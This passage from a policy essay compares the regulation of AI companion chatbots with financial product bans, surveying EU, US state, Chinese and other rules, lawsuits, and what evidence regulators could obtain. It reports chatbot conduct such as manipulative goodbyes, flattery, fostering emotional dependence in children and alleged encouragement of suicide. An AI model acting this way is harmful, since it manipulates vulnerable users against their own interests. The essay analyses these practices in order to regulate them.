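But the formula already predicted that most customers would lose, and roughly how many, so ESMA's data only had to confirm it. No such formula exists for chatbots, so a regulator with loss figures of the same quality could not tell whether the product had caused the losses. I therefore think regulators should usually require a randomized test before permanently restricting a feature, even though ESMA acted without one.

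The amount of proof should also depend on what the regulator wants to do. A plausible concern about a feature should be enough to order a test, which costs the company some money and has little effect on users. Removing a manipulative feature with no clear benefit needs evidence that it works against users, such as a test showing that it makes people stay when they want to leave. Banning AI companions for adults would need evidence nearly as strong as the evidence against binary options, showing that most users end up worse off and that there is little benefit to offset the harm. The current evidence is far weaker than that.

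Companies hold most of the relevant data and could avoid regulation by refusing to share it. The researchers Amy Orben and Nathan Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", according to the University of Cambridge. If a company obstructs independent research and isn't open about its own safety tests, regulators would need less evidence to start testing possible remedies. Panels of affected people or experts could set the thresholds. The proposal reduces the evidence needed for testing but not for bans. That seems right, because a company's silence is suspicious but doesn't show how much harm it has caused. Regulators would also have to distinguish a company that hides its results from a small one that has never had the staff to produce any.

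Regulators can also act on incomplete evidence by making measures temporary. ESMA renewed its temporary ban in December 2018, reporting that it had found nothing to contradict its original concern. A chatbot rule would need to run longer than ESMA's three-month period, which is too short to observe dependence. A regulator could suspend a suspect feature for most users for a year, keep it for a random group who had agreed to take part, and let the suspension lapse if the two groups turned out the same.

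## What rules now apply to companion chatbots?

Most of the new rules on companion chatbots protect children, although the main trials of these products studied adults. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with companion chatbot laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September, and the other nine, including Connecticut's SB 5, take effect in 2027. China has had national rules since July 2026. The European Union has a general ban on harmful manipulation by AI and is considering two proposals that would go further.

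| Rule | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | In force since February 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act | Minors | Proposal of 17 September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | All consumers | Proposal of 11 November 2026 |
| China's measures on human-like AI | All users | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| New York's first companion law | All users | In force since November 2025 |
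| New York's S. 9051-B | Under-18s | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Under-18s | Starts 1 January 2027, mostly 1 July 2027 |

None of these rules stops an ordinary adult from using an AI companion.

### Bans for children

The binary options ban protected retail clients, a class that includes almost every adult. For chatbots, lawmakers have mostly drawn the line at 18.

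New York's new law goes furthest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply that it has a personal relationship with the child, make emotional appeals, flatter the child or encourage secrecy. A chatbot without these features is hardly a companion, so the law comes close to banning companionship for children, though they can still use the chatbot for other purposes.

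The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user. A research or customer service bot is exempt only if it cannot respond on other subjects, so ChatGPT appears to be covered. An operator must check a user's age before offering any of the twelve features. An adult who refuses the check will get the children's version. Operators must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification, and must delete the data afterwards, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse).

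The Business Council, a New York employers' lobby, objected in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the law was overbroad and would effectively ban minors from essential tools. The claim about a ban goes too far, since a homework tool can work without flattering students or claiming to have feelings. But the law does cover harmless behavior. It bans "personal opinions", so a chatbot might break it by telling a student which of two essay openings it preferred.

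Companies have an interest in narrow definitions for the same reason. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempted some of their key products.

The EU's proposed KIDS Act would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). It sets no such age for chatbots. The European Parliament had wanted a minimum age of 16 for both social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). A July 2026 report for the Commission advised against unsupervised social media access for under-13s and said that companies should have to show that their services are safe for minors (MLex,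 *Under-13s shouldn't be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says*, 2026).

A minimum age would have to cover general assistants to have much effect. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, describes a French survey in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their children did. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

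Several bills in the US Congress would set national rules. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would instead require parental settings and independent audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a third bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). Ambrose prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification and bans. She fears that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much, which is a good argument for a federal law but not for having no law.

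### Bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already prohibits some manipulative systems for users of any age. A regulator has to show that:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they lead someone to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made;
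- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only when the harm is significant. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied could plausibly meet the first three conditions. The fourth is harder to meet, because the most effective of these tactics kept people for an average of only about 80 extra seconds. The Act recognizes that harm can accumulate over time, and the Commission's guidelines cite companion apps that make people emotionally dependent as an example of possible psychological harm. But a regulator would still need evidence that the dependence caused serious harm. The condition resembles the "significant investor protection concern"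 that ESMA had to show, but ESMA could cite a loss rate.

The Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, even without proof of significant harm, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban would apply to every business that sells to consumers online, while a similar rule in the existing Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. The European Commission told Parliament that it had made a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design under the Digital Services Act in February 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

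The proposal also includes a blacklist of designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. This is the closest counterpart to the product intervention power, since it would let a regulator ban a single harmful feature across the whole market. The power to extend the list may face a legal challenge, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the member states. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

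Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would start to apply only a year after the act enters into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say the proposal puts many valuable ideas into legal language, but they question its scope, its coherence and whether it would protect people effectively.

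### Design duties

Financial product governance rules made firms design products that suited their customers, and Britain's gambling rules banned features such as autoplay. California's Adam's Law does something similar for children's chatbots. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, operators that allow children must assess the risks of a new or substantially modified chatbot before releasing it. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from:

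- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently;
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship;
- claiming a special understanding of the child, or expressing romantic interest;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- praising the child excessively.

These rules cover the tactics that researchers have documented, except perhaps the one that works best and annoys users least, which is hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say. The hint neither asks the user to stay nor appeals to their feelings, so a company could argue that neither state's law covers it. New York does prohibit outputs that "optimize user engagement", but only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails.

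California and New York also treat mistakes differently. California requires "reasonable measures", whereas New York's ban has no such qualification. Language models' replies vary, so no developer can guarantee that a model will never flatter anyone. If a chatbot flattered minors in one reply out of 1,000, a million replies would include 1,000 violations. At New York's maximum of $25,000 each, penalties could reach $25 million if courts counted every reply separately. A company might find it cheaper to exclude children altogether. California's standard is more open to dispute, but it gives companies a reason to keep improving a product that children can use.

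### When does attachment become dependency?

Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require providers to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. The duty would apply to both companion and general chatbots. A chatbot inside a social network or game could not turn on automatically or push minors to use it.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 is narrower. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that it does not ban emotional engagement, which may be what makes a companion useful to a lonely teenager. Companies would have to predict which designs turn ordinary attachment into dependency, and the same design may affect a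 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message is obviously harmful, but months of such messages may teach the child to rely on the chatbot instead of on people. A regulator who reads replies one at a time would miss this. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly mention training, even though training on users' approval can produce agreeable, humanlike behavior that nobody designed.

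Much depends on the meaning of "likely." In Kirk's trial with adults, signs of dependency were about 4 percentage points more common with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. The warm chatbot passes easily if "likely" means that most users become dependent, but it could fail if the word means a real risk for a minority. Even then, the company could reply that average emotional health did not change. Courts or guidelines would have to settle both the threshold and which measure to use.

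New York bans specific outputs, so its attorney general need not show that any child became dependent. That makes the law much easier to enforce, but it also prohibits warmth that would have done no harm. The European approach targets the harm, but it relies on a concept that researchers have not agreed how to measure. Until they do, a list of banned features seems the better choice, provided that regulators can revise it as evidence arrives.

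### Memory as a risk and a safeguard

A chatbot's memory helps create attachment, but it can also protect users. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot with no record of that conversation may treat a vague message the next morning as small talk. The three main texts handle this conflict differently.

| Text | What a chatbot may not carry over for minors | Exception for safety |
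|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Information from earlier interactions, by default | Yes, where necessary |
| Adam's Law | Earlier conversations, by default | Yes |
| New York's S. 9051-B | Health and personal matters from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | None stated |

New York's rule could stop a chatbot from using the information that would help in a crisis. The state's attorney general can issue regulations and may be able to fix this. California's rule is more flexible in another way, because parents can turn memory on. Users aged 16 and 17 can have memory on by default if the operator has controls that stop it from weakening the operator's safeguards.

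### Reminders and time limits

Stake limits and slower games reduce a gambler's expected loss per hour. Time limits on chatbots are only loosely comparable, since an hour with a chatbot has no fixed cost.

The earliest laws rely on reminders. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires that, at least every three hours of continuing use, operators remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's first companion law requires a similar notice, for users of all ages, that the chatbot is not human. Few people will chat long enough to see either notice. The heaviest user in Fang's month-long trial averaged about 28 minutes a day, and someone who chats for two hours each morning, afternoon and evening never reaches three continuous hours.

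Adam's Law replaces the reminder with default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day for children, which only a parent can change. It also turns off push notifications by default. The daily limit still allows 730 hours a year, so it will leave most users unaffected, like Britain's £5 limit on slots. It covers only one company's chatbots, so a child with apps from three companies could use them for six hours a day. Germany addressed this problem in online sports betting with a single deposit cap across all operators.

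Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in California's rules. It deletes SB 243's duties toward minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but the duties replacing them do not start until July. Until then, the state would require neither the three-hour reminder nor the new limits.

China's rules cover adults as well, and require companies to detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and limit excessive use, according to Xinhua (2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes the December 2025 draft, which proposed a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. The easy exit may matter more than the prompt, because manipulative goodbyes are effective at keeping users in a conversation.

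Carnegie Endowment (2026) found it unclear whether China's draft rules covered only companion chatbots or almost every chatbot. The final rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude work assistants, customer service and education. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* notes that five government bodies issued them together and cited emotional dependency among the risks. Because the rules exclude work assistants, they could miss people who use a general assistant for company. These people may well outnumber the users of companion apps.

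### Warnings

CFD firms had to publish the percentage of their retail accounts that lost money. The disclosures required by chatbot laws are less informative. SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has similarly required disclosure that a chatbot is an AI.

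Most companion app users already know that the app is software, so they learn little from the notice. The CFD warning gave customers a figure they could not have worked out themselves and let them compare firms.

The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to show the real-money value of anything priced in a virtual currency that users buy. In products aimed at minors or known to be used by them, companies would have to turn the currency off by default for minors until a parent approved it. All five companion apps in the Rauh audit sold such currency, so these rules would probably affect them more directly than the rest of the proposal.

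### Privacy and online safety laws

Regulators can also punish a company under older laws, much as they fined binary options firms for misconduct before anyone banned the product. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American developer of Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data and no proper age check, although the company said the app was not for minors. The authority had already ordered Replika in 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. The fine was for how Luka handled data, so it set no precedent on emotional dependence.

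Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share or search for content, so a chatbot that only holds one-to-one conversations can fall outside it. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers follow the act's rules on illegal content. Those rules would not cover a companion chatbot that discourages users from leaving but produces no illegal content.

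In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to check ages and keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. Breaches carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025, the country's online safety regulator sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies and Chai Research, requiring them to explain how they protected children.

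### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can make a company pay for past harm and hand over internal documents. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and similar ones from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without publishing the terms.

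The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection law.

Social media companies have lost cases that reached a jury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their products, in a case brought by a young woman who had used them since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A day earlier a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. TikTok and Snap had settled the Los Angeles case before the trial, and Meta and Google said they would appeal.

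The plaintiffs attacked the design of the apps partly because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post. A chatbot company seems to have a weaker claim to that protection, since its own system writes the messages.

Litigation over social media also revealed that Meta had abandoned an experiment on leaving Facebook, and that an employee had compared Instagram to a drug in an internal chat. Companion chatbot companies may have similar material, but because the families settled, no jury will hear it in their cases. It makes sense for a family to accept a good offer, even if the public would have learned more from a trial. Lawsuit documents are also selective, because each side looks for what helps its case. They can show that a company knew about a risk, but rarely how many users it affected.

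### Which rules would produce account-level data?

ESMA, ASIC and *Patterns of Play* all used data from customers' accounts. No companion chatbot law requires companies to provide equivalent data, which would pair each person's use and spending with a measure of harm.

| Source | What it produces | Each user's use and spending | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 annual reports | Number of crisis referrals, and the company's protocols | No | No |
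| Adam's Law audits | A report on whether the company follows the law | No | Tests of safeguards only |
| Federal Trade Commission orders | Answers to the agency's questions | If the agency asks | If the company has one |
| Lawsuits | Internal documents and the plaintiff's records | Usually the plaintiff's only | Usually the plaintiff's only |

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the past year, and forbids them to include any personal information. If a company's total rises from 10,000 to 20,000, it may have more users in distress, more users overall, or better detection. The law doesn't require companies to report their number of users, so nobody could calculate a referral rate from the reports alone.

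Adam's Law gives auditors access to whatever documents they reasonably need, but requires them to assess only whether the company complied. The state's attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause. The first audits are due by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, or about $64 million a year, so most specialist companion apps are probably exempt too. The audits will start with large general assistants. The KIDS Act has a similar weakness, because it would exempt micro and small enterprises from monitoring their chatbots' risks after release.

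The Federal Trade Commission has the broadest power. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test for harm. It can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it could in principle demand account records. These inquiries are slow, though: the agency sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

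New York's attorney general might get closer to the missing revenue figure, because the new law lets the state recover any profits a company made from a violation. To claim them, the attorney general would have to work out how much the banned feature had earned, most naturally from the company's records of spending by users with and without it.

Adam's Law restricts the use of children's personal information largely to running the service, keeping users safe and complying with the law. A regulator would therefore probably need explicit permission to link children's accounts to a survey, as the gambling researchers did for adults, even with names removed. The survey itself would be easier to run because the law requires companies to test their safety features on representative samples of children and parents by 2028 and every two years after that. Companies could ask the same families how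 much the child uses the chatbot, whether the child has tried to cut down and how the child is doing.
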